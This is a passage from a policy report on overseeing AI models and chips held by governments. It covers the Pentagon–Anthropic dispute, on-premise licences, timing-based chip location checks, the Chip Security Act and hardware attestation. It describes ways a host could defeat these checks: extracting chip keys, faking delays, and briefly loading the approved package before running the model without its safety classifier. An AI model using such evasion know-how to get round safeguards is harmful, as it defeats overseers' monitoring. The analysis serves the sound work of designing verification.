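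The Pentagon has looked for a way to modify military AI systems without relying on the developer. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guide for contracting officers on acquiring intellectual property rights in these systems. The Department needs suppliers to grant it the right to modify and upgrade them "with or without their participation". A government that could retrain the weights itself would escape most of the developer's leverage, along with any limits the developer had trained in. Few governments have the staff to do this well with a frontier model.

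None of it gives the developer any information about how its current models are used, though the developer can still influence how future ones behave. Anthropic could, in theory, make the next Claude refuse to help with mass surveillance without ever learning whether anyone had asked the last one to try. For a regulator, this is close to the opposite of what a cloud provider offers, since a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses but has little say over what the customer's software does.

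### Whose veto?

The government objects to a private company deciding which lawful military operations go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line, an arrangement commanders cannot plan around. The appeals court majority took seriously the prospect of constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI staying in the business while reserving control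 over lawful uses.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for Anthropic's two limits. On weapons, he argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, and he offered to work with the Department on improving it. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

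The argument about weapons is the stronger one for a vendor to make, because a manufacturer knows how its product fails and can reasonably publish limits on its use, as aircraft makers do with maximum speeds. The limit also has a natural end, since it should be lifted once the model is good enough. The argument about surveillance concerns what the law ought to be, and a company has no special standing on that question. Congress and the courts do, but they struggle to see what happens on classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal may have filled a real gap, though clumsily.

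No government should accept a supplier's power to halt a model during an operation, but on the evidence Anthropic did not have that power. Refusing to sell for certain purposes is a different kind of veto, and contractors are ordinarily free to use it. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government can choose not to buy if it dislikes the terms. The government replied that Claude was already inside its contractors' products, so declining to buy would not remove it. Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules on subcontractors could deal with that problem.

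The Washington ruling is in tension with OpenAI's deal. The majority's test is whether a supplier can control a product in a way that denies its use, whatever the motive. A company that runs live classifiers over military prompts and updates them at its own discretion seems to fit that description better than one that cannot see or change its model after delivery. The Department signed with OpenAI anyway, presumably because OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes". A developer that wants to monitor more closely now has to consider that the customer could one day call the monitoring itself a security risk. Anthropic raised a broader version of this concern in its request for a rehearing, arguing that US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

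If an American court accepts that the limits an American developer trained into its model are a supply chain risk to the American military, a foreign government, such as France's or Saudi Arabia's, can make the same argument about its own use of the model. Its case would be stronger, because it has no vote in Washington and no influence over the developer. Such buyers would have one more argument for open-weight models, or for a contract that lets them retrain what they buy.

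### Commercial on-premise licences

Companies that license models to banks, manufacturers and ordinary public bodies face the same limits. Some have published their model weights and restrict use only through the licence. In 2024 the French developer Mistral released Mistral Large 2 for research and non-commercial use, and required businesses to buy a commercial licence to run it on their own servers. The Canadian developer Cohere released Command R the same year under a similar non-commercial licence with an acceptable-use policy, while selling private installations to companies. Anyone could download either model, and a firm that used one commercially without paying would have left no trace at Mistral or Cohere. The developer would have found out, if at all, from one of the firm's employees or its press releases.

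Google installs Gemini only on hardware it has certified, so it at least knows who received a copy, but it can't see anything more at an air-gapped site.

Licences can try to make up for this with an audit clause, which is common in business software. The clause lets the vendor, or an accountant it appoints, inspect records to check that the customer has paid for every installation. An auditor can compare the number of servers with the number in the contract, and may be able to look at usage totals if the software keeps them. But to find out whether the customer used the model to screen job applicants illegally, the auditor would need the prompts, and customers often buy an on-premise model to keep those away from outsiders. A ministry can usually refuse any audit on security grounds, or insist that its own people carry it out.

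A licence can expire after a fixed term, such as a year, after which the customer must stop using the model and delete it. Software can enforce the date by checking a key before it loads the weights. On an isolated machine, though, the software has to rely on the host's clock, and whoever controls the machine can alter the clock or the software. An honest customer will renew the licence or delete the model, but to enforce the term against a dishonest one, the vendor would need a control built into the chip itself. The vendor also cannot confirm a deletion from outside, since a copied file is identical to the original and the customer's word is the only evidence that no copy remains.

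Developers also publish safety frameworks that commit them to particular tests and safeguards before they release a model with dangerous abilities. Some of those safeguards assume a hosted service. Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models, for example, can work on a customer's premises only if the customer keeps the logs and someone reviews them. To follow its own framework, a developer has to decide how to handle such safeguards before it hands over the weights. It can decline to license its strongest model for on-premise use, as OpenAI declined to put its models on edge devices, or it can require the customer to do its own monitoring as a condition of the sale, knowing that it will never see the results.

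## Verifying where chips are

Chips are easier to track than copied weights because each chip is a physical object with its own serial number. Each advanced AI chip also carries a unique secret key. *Location verification* is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is.

The US government wants to verify chip locations mainly because smugglers take chips to China. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's case for the bill, puts the number smuggled in 2024 at 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips are smuggled into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The research group Epoch AI points to Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore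 cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported, which is the kind of gap a location check should expose.

GPS often cannot locate chips inside a data centre because its signals do not get through the walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. It is also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that faking it can cost as little as $200 and recommends timing a chip's replies instead.

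### Timing a reply

The verifier sets up *landmark servers* in known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare a signed reply in advance and leave it on a computer near the landmark.

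The delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. The true distance is normally much shorter, since cables do not run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, so a limit that holds whatever equipment is used has to assume that speed, which gives 1,500 km.

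Suppose a chip should be in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km at the speed of light in fibre, or 450 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald, who helped rate export checks, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chip therefore can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, but officials still don't know whether it is in Johor, in Singapore or on a ship in between. Replies to several landmarks would narrow this down, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

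If the next reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km, which includes southern China as well as Johor. The chip may have moved, the network may be congested, or the owner may be delaying the reply. Because a signal can be delayed but can't travel faster than light, the method can prove that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away. A regulator can't use a slow reply to show that a chip is in China, only that its owner has failed to show that it isn't.

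This works well when the permitted place is far from the forbidden one, but it is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the chip's signing time. IAPS estimates that timing methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

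### Cost and weak points

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip, would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. At the price implied by the smuggling estimate, $12.5 million would buy about 300 chips. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100.

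The security of the method is more contested. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attackers can only add delay, which would look suspicious and widen the area where the chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary with unusually fast private links could make replies arrive sooner than expected. Both claims can be true because the formula's limit always holds but is often too loose to be useful. A verifier may tighten it by assuming ordinary internet delays, and such an adversary could exploit that assumption.

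Both the landmarks and the key inside the chip have to be secure. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype was up to 100% accurate in small tests.

IAPS thinks that timing checks combined with a central registry of chips would make it impractical for most adversaries other than states to fake chip locations on a large scale. With sovereign compute, the potential adversary is a state that has the chips in its own building for years. A timing check on a government's data centre is probably good evidence that staff have not stolen the chips and a contractor has not resold them, but weaker evidence that the government itself has not moved them.

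The check also can't detect smugglers diverting a shipment before installation, because a chip can't respond while it is in a crate. For some high-risk shipments, US authorities have hidden trackers in the servers, according to Reuters reporting in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have mostly overlooked. That seems fair, since a lead is useful only if someone can follow it up. CSET accordingly recommends pairing timing checks with physical inspections.

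### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA already uses a version of the method in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, will have to use the service, which owners could previously decline, to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It will also send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026).

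The service covers fewer chips than smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 alone. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a ministry that owns and runs its chips can presumably still decline.

NVIDIA would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be checking its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Without such a record, nobody receiving a reply from Johor would know whether the chip should be there.

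### A site that cannot answer

A chip on an air-gapped network never receives the location challenge, so it cannot reply. How strongly a missing reply counts as evidence against the chip's owner depends on how often honest owners' chips also fail to reply.

Suppose a verifier tracks 10,000 connected chips, and smugglers have taken 100 of them to China and keep them offline. In any given week, 2% of the other 9,900 also fail to respond because of repairs or network faults. Of the 298 silent chips, 100 are in China, so each has about a one in three chance of being there, compared with one in a hundred before the check. That is high enough to justify a visit. If the other 9,900 chips were at air-gapped sites, all 10,000 would be silent, and the chance for each would still be one in a hundred.

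Any rule that treats a silent chip as a violation would therefore ban air-gapped sites, including those of close allies. But under a general exemption, smugglers could explain a silent chip by claiming that it was on an isolated network. A workable exemption would have to list the chips' serial numbers and address before they go silent, and require the host to report any chips it moves, scraps or replaces. It would also need another way to check where the chips are, because the list relies on the host's own reports.

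The simplest substitute is to check the chips' location once, after installation and before the host cuts the connection. This would show that they were in roughly the right place on that date. A landmark server inside the site could also time the chips' responses over the local network and save signed results for someone to carry out on a drive. The verifier would still have to confirm where that server was. The host's security officers would probably object to a foreign-made device on an isolated network, even one that recorded only chip identities and response times.

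A government may have good reasons to refuse even this much. Its enemies would be interested in a foreign company's database of where its military keeps chips, as Iran's threat against the Abu Dhabi campus suggests.

### Going to look

The remaining methods don't depend on a network connection to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rated both these and the timing method by judgement, without testing them. The last column of the table shows how the methods apply to an air-gapped site.

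| Method | Rating | Access required | At an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Works, but mostly covers the journey there |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Works if the host admits inspectors |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Needs a separate video link out of the building |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Needs a temporary video link |
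| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Works if the host lets chips leave |
| Timing replies | High | Not invasive | Does not work |

Before an on-site inspection, the owner sends the inspectors its licence, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list. They need to know how many chips should be there, but BIS's records are a poor guide because they cover what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site holds today. Even without exact numbers, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the chips its owner bought.

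The alleged use of dummy servers in the 2026 Super Micro case suggests that inspectors can be deceived. According to Epoch AI, the case involved $2.5 billion in diverted chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the staff who escort inspectors, testing whether the equipment works and looking for tampered labels. A stronger test, which would work inside an air-gapped building, is for an inspector to have a powered-on chip sign a statement of its identity.

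Cameras are cheaper, and nuclear inspectors have used them for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps cameras in tamper-evident containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed them at missile-engine test stands. AI-generated video now makes a faked feed a serious risk. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage, with each camera in view of another. In a video walkthrough, the auditor can, without warning, ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. These precautions make sense for a commercial data centre, but a defence ministry is unlikely to allow live video from a room of classified machines.

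In a recall, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chips were genuine and send them back. If an owner had sold a tenth of its chips and BIS recalled 30, the chance that at least one was missing would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it had sold only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 26%, and BIS would have to recall about 300 chips to reach 95%.

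Recalls wouldn't disrupt an ordinary data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, and suggest that BIS keep spare chips to lend out. But security officers at an air-gapped site might refuse to reinstall a chip that had spent a week in a foreign embassy, or to accept a loaned one. The site could write off the recalled chips instead, which for 30 chips would cost more than $1 million at the prices implied by the smuggling estimate. A returned chip shows only that the owner could get hold of it in time, not which building it came from. Since 48 hours is long enough for an international flight, the courier's collection record matters as much as the deadline.

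CSET rates recalls less favorably than Avellar and Grunewald do. It ranks mail-in and video inspections below the combination of timing checks and physical visits. Timing checks are unavailable at an air-gapped site, so only the visits remain from that combination.

Visits can also mislead by confirming only what the host has declared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Inspectors could likewise count 10,000 chips in a declared building and miss others in an undeclared one. This is a bigger problem for chips that the state bought through a front company than for chips whose sale left a record.

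### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require some means of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone illegally to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The fullest recent text is the version the bill's sponsor offered in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

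Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary of Commerce chooses the method. The options include periodic on-site audits or inventories, timing checks through a trusted landmark server, and periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. The attestation option requires a company with a US headquarters, or its subsidiary, to keep continuous control of the chips. It would suit a data centre that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi much better than one that an Emirati ministry runs for itself.

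For an air-gapped site run by its own government, only the audits remain. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill includes them partly to protect offline deployments such as air-gapped data centres. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, so Commerce could write the kind of exemption described above. The bill does not oblige foreign governments to admit auditors, and if a government refused, Commerce's main recourse would be to withhold the next shipment.

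The bill also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a set area, or physical changes to hardware. It allows but does not require the Secretary to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The Secretary can waive the bill's requirements if they burden US competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions are met.

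Under the June text, Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law, propose rules within 270 days and have the requirement in force within a year. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, chips could ship without any such mechanism until late December 2027. The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give an owner time to move chips. Both criticisms seem right, though Commerce could act before the deadlines.

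In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's own staff had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. NVIDIA's decision two weeks later to impose Fleet Intelligence on neoclouds makes Foster's account easier to believe, but it doesn't show how well the method would hold up against a determined adversary, which is CSET's main concern.

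The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031, to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention sending inspectors abroad, so exporters or private auditors would presumably pay for most visits.

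In July lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will very probably become law. The negotiators' final text was still due in early December, and its options and deadlines may differ from those in the June version.

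Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect.

### The right place, the wrong use

Even a perfect timing system would provide little information about who is using a chip. In the earlier example of the Malaysian data centre with a restricted tenant, all 5,000 chips would still respond promptly from Malaysia.

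The timing method may not distinguish one government user from another. The best accuracy that CSET expects is a circle with a 20-mile radius, which covers more than four times the area of Singapore. A capital city's health ministry, army headquarters and intelligence service could all fit inside it, and the government could move chips between them without the landmark detecting the move.

An inspection would reveal that move. But an inspector who found all 10,000 chips in a ministry's air-gapped racks would know only that nobody had sold them. The serial numbers would match whether the ministry was using the chips to detect tax fraud or to design a missile.

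## Hardware attestation

A verifier who wants to know what software a rack of chips is running needs evidence from the chips themselves, and *attestation* supplies some of it. A chip signs a statement about its identity or its software with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Cloud companies already use attestation to show customers that a rented machine is safe for confidential data. Under governance proposals, a model developer or regulator could use it to check on the machine's owner.

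### From the key to the signed report

The manufacturer gives each chip its own pair of keys. It puts the private key into the silicon, where software should not be able to read it, and issues a certificate for the public key. NVIDIA's H100 has such keys, according to a RAND study that Ansari draws on.

At start-up, the chip measures its software. A *measurement* is a hash, a short string of digits that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. Each program measures the next before starting it, and the chip folds every hash into a running value:

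M(new) = H(M(old) ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every program in the chain and their order, so a later program cannot erase the trace of an earlier one. The H100 also has *secure boot*, which refuses to start firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, whereas measurement only records what was loaded.

The verifier then sends a random number, as in the location checks described earlier, and the chip signs it together with its measurements. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, and compares the measurements with the expected values. To know those values, it needs a copy of the approved software or must trust someone who has one, because a hash alone does not show what the program does.

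An AI server needs several attestation checks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype in which attestation covers the operating system image, the programs that may run, their start-up commands and the storage they can reach. Another program checks the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the AI work, and the model starts only if the GPU passes. Attestation has to cover start-up commands because changing one setting might switch off a safety classifier without altering the classifier program.

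### What a valid report proves

If the key is still secret and the chip works as designed, a valid attestation report proves that a particular chip had loaded particular software at some moment after the verifier sent its random number. The table applies this to the five questions from the start of this report.

| Question | What a valid report adds |
|---|---|
| Who is the user? | Nothing, only the identity of the chip |
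| Where are the chips? | Nothing, unless the verifier also times the reply |
| How much compute? | Nothing, unless the approved software counts it |
| What kind of workload? | Which program the chip had loaded |
| What is it for? | Nothing |

The measurement is taken when the software loads, so it stays the same if an intruder later takes over the program through a bug.

More advanced hardware would not reveal the purpose of a computation either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chips used to search a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them, so the hardware cannot detect which.

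A report also covers only the chip that signed it. A ministry with 10,000 chips could present perfect reports from 1,000 of them and train any model it wanted on the other 9,000. To rule this out, the verifier would have to know how many chips the ministry has and account for all the time each one was in use or idle.

### What works today and what is still a proposal

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rated how close twenty hardware mechanisms were to use. The table shows the ones that depend on features inside the chip. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear path to building a "speculative" one.

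| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Oversight built on the attestation in today's commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Proof of what a large AI job did, without revealing the model or data | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Licences and off-switches enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
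| Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start | Speculative |

Today's chips therefore have the basic ingredients for attestation: a built-in key, secure boot and signed reports. According to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 the protected mode on GPUs did not support jobs spread across several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would. Because large models need many chips at once, a verifier has to know which generation a site owns.

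**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** (flexHEGs) would add a second processor to each AI chip. Petrie and colleagues proposed them in a study for ARIA, a British government research funder. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside a sealed enclosure. It could check the data and instructions passing in and out and sign claims about them. Thousands of these processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

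The same hardware could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices, running the required safeguards, could use them. A developer would then worry less about copies that a customer had failed to delete, since they would be useless on unapproved devices.

The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding the feature to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started now, the new chips would therefore displace the old ones in 3.7 to 7.9 years, between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,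 thought that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in under two years.

A **workload receipt** is a signed record of a single job. It might contain hashes of the model, the input and the output, along with the time and the chip's identity. The operator could keep the job private and later prove to an auditor which model produced a disputed answer.

The value of a signed training record depends on who holds the signing key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model for an engineer and issues a signed record with hashes that let others check the result. The platform signs every record with a single key pair that it manages itself. If a ministry ran the platform, the signature would show only that the ministry had vouched for its own record.

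*Aegon* (2026) describes receipts that an Android phone signs when an AI agent on it reads web content. The signing key cannot leave a tamper-resistant component in the phone. The phone can collect receipts while offline and submit them later in a batch, as an air-gapped data centre would need to do. For AI services in data centres, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found academic work on receipts for individual outputs but no vendor product.

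Receipts prove that some jobs took place, but not that there were no others. A ministry could hand over every receipt for its tax-fraud work and none for its missile work. Numbering the receipts would expose gaps in the sequence, but a job run with different software might never produce a receipt.

**Expiring licences** would make a chip stop or slow down unless someone renewed them. Ansari describes an "offline licensing" scheme from RAND in which a GPU with a lapsed licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee.

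James Petrie's more detailed design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. Every block would have an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Unlike a software licence on an isolated machine, an allowance of this kind does not depend on a clock that the host can change. If each chip received about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for 90 days at a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the allowance would last 225 days at 40% utilisation, whatever date the host had set. Staff could carry the renewal in on a disk. Each of Petrie's blocks would generate a random number that the new licence had to match, so the host could not reuse an old licence.

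An expiring licence alone does not show the supplier how the chips were used. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing the licence only if auditors have received evidence that past use followed the rules. A host that withheld its reports would then lose the use of its chips.

### An air-gapped ministry

Suppose a ministry runs a licensed model on 64 chips in an air-gapped room, and the licence requires the developer's safety classifier to score every prompt. Before delivery, the two sides agree on a software package containing the model, the classifier and the program that runs them, and the developer records the package's measurement. Each month the developer sends the ministry a new random number. An official carries it into the room, the servers sign their reports, and the official brings the reports out on a disk or as printed codes. This would probably work with attestation already on the market,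 if the chips' protected mode can cover a model of that size.

If the reports are valid, the developer learns that 64 genuine chips had loaded the approved package, including the classifier. The package could also count how many prompts it processed and how many it flagged, and have the chips sign the totals. That would give the developer more information than Anthropic receives from Claude Gov, whose risk scores it cannot see. The developer still would not see the prompts or know why users sent them.

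The air gap makes it harder to tell when the chips signed their reports. An online chip replies almost immediately, but if the official collects the number on 1 March and returns with the reports on 8 March, the chips could have signed them at any time that week. The ministry could load the approved package for an hour, collect the signatures, and run a version without the classifier for the rest of the month. The developer might notice this from the totals, since 200 prompts in a month would be very few for a ministry with 3,000 analysts, but only if it knows roughly how much the ministry normally uses the model.

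The developer also has to trust several things that it cannot check from outside:

- The chip maker issued its certificates properly and kept its own signing keys safe.
- Nobody has extracted the private keys from the 64 chips.
- The approved package has no flaw that would let the host bypass the classifier while the measurement stays the same.
- The ministry is not running another copy of the model on chips outside the agreement.

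The last assumption is the hardest to justify for a state, which may own thousands of other chips. The ministry can do its sensitive work on those chips if the weights are not encrypted or if an open-weight model meets its needs.

The ministry reveals the identities of the 64 chips and the software version it runs. An attacker might use the version to work out which security flaws the ministry has not fixed. Totals are more sensitive because a sudden rise in flagged prompts about explosives could reveal an operation, and a US court could order an American developer to hand over the figures.

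The ministry can limit this by inspecting everything before it leaves. In the prototype from *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure*, the service must declare a report to the user before sending it to the provider. In a test, the text the provider received matched the signed declaration exactly. An official at an air-gapped site can read the measurements and totals in a report, but a digital signature looks like random digits, so the official could not easily tell whether it hid a few bytes of other data. A neutral third party could check the reports and tell the developer only whether they passed.

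### The operator holds the hardware

Most commercial attestation is meant to protect cloud customers from each other and from remote attackers. In the ministry's case, the party that might cheat owns the building and can open the servers. Ansari quotes RAND's judgement that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial attestation systems.

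Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign a false report about any software, and the verifier will accept it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks, and it matters just as much for reports about software. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Ansari argues that a state with a specialised laboratory could break into a few chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible, so he worries more about a backdoor inserted during manufacturing. This is reassuring for a site that trains frontier models on 10,000 chips, but much less so for the ministry, which would need only 64 keys. If the developer accepted reports from any genuine chip, not just the 64 on its list, the ministry would need only one key. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated no mechanism as adequate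 against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Defenders of hardware verification reply that it does not have to be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between checking past use and guaranteeing future use. A *tamper-evident* enclosure is enough to check past use, because a state that wants to look honest will be afraid of leaving marks. Guaranteeing future use requires a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the chip before anyone can reach the keys, because the guarantee must also hold against a state that no longer cares about its reputation. Ansari prefers the tamper-evident standard for states and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on inspectors finding evidence of cheating.

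Someone must inspect a seal to learn whether it is broken, and an air-gapped site cannot transmit a picture of it, so attestation there still requires visits, or at least the return of sealed parts. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for immature technology. This helps a verifier whom the host is willing to admit, but a ministry that chose attestation to keep foreigners out of the building would gain little from substituting access for technology.

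Another reply is to use redundant checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is security features on the chip. The others include devices attached to the outside of the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. They think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but expect both these and the external devices to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

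Redundancy is more valuable when the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But a minister who could order engineers to open the servers could probably also order the staff to keep quiet. Spies and defectors are harder for the minister to control.

### Hidden access and remote shut-off

Buyers worry that a chip that can report on itself might also send reports secretly or accept commands from someone else. China raised this concern officially on 31 July 2025, when its cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, which the United States had allowed the company to resume selling in China about two weeks earlier. The regulator said that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of its "backdoor safety risks", according to an Associated Press story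 in Fortune (2025). NVIDIA denied that the chip had a backdoor. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and it does not prove that the chip had such a feature.

The dispute still threatened sales. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Beijing also wants its own chip industry to grow, so security may not have been the only motive.

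NVIDIA shares many of the buyers' objections. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warned that they would damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

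These objections apply much more to expiring licences than to attestation. A signed attestation report doesn't require outside access to the machine, and the owner of an air-gapped site decides whether the report leaves the building. An expiring licence takes some of that control away even if the site has no network connection, because the supplier can stop the chips by not sending the disk with the next renewal.

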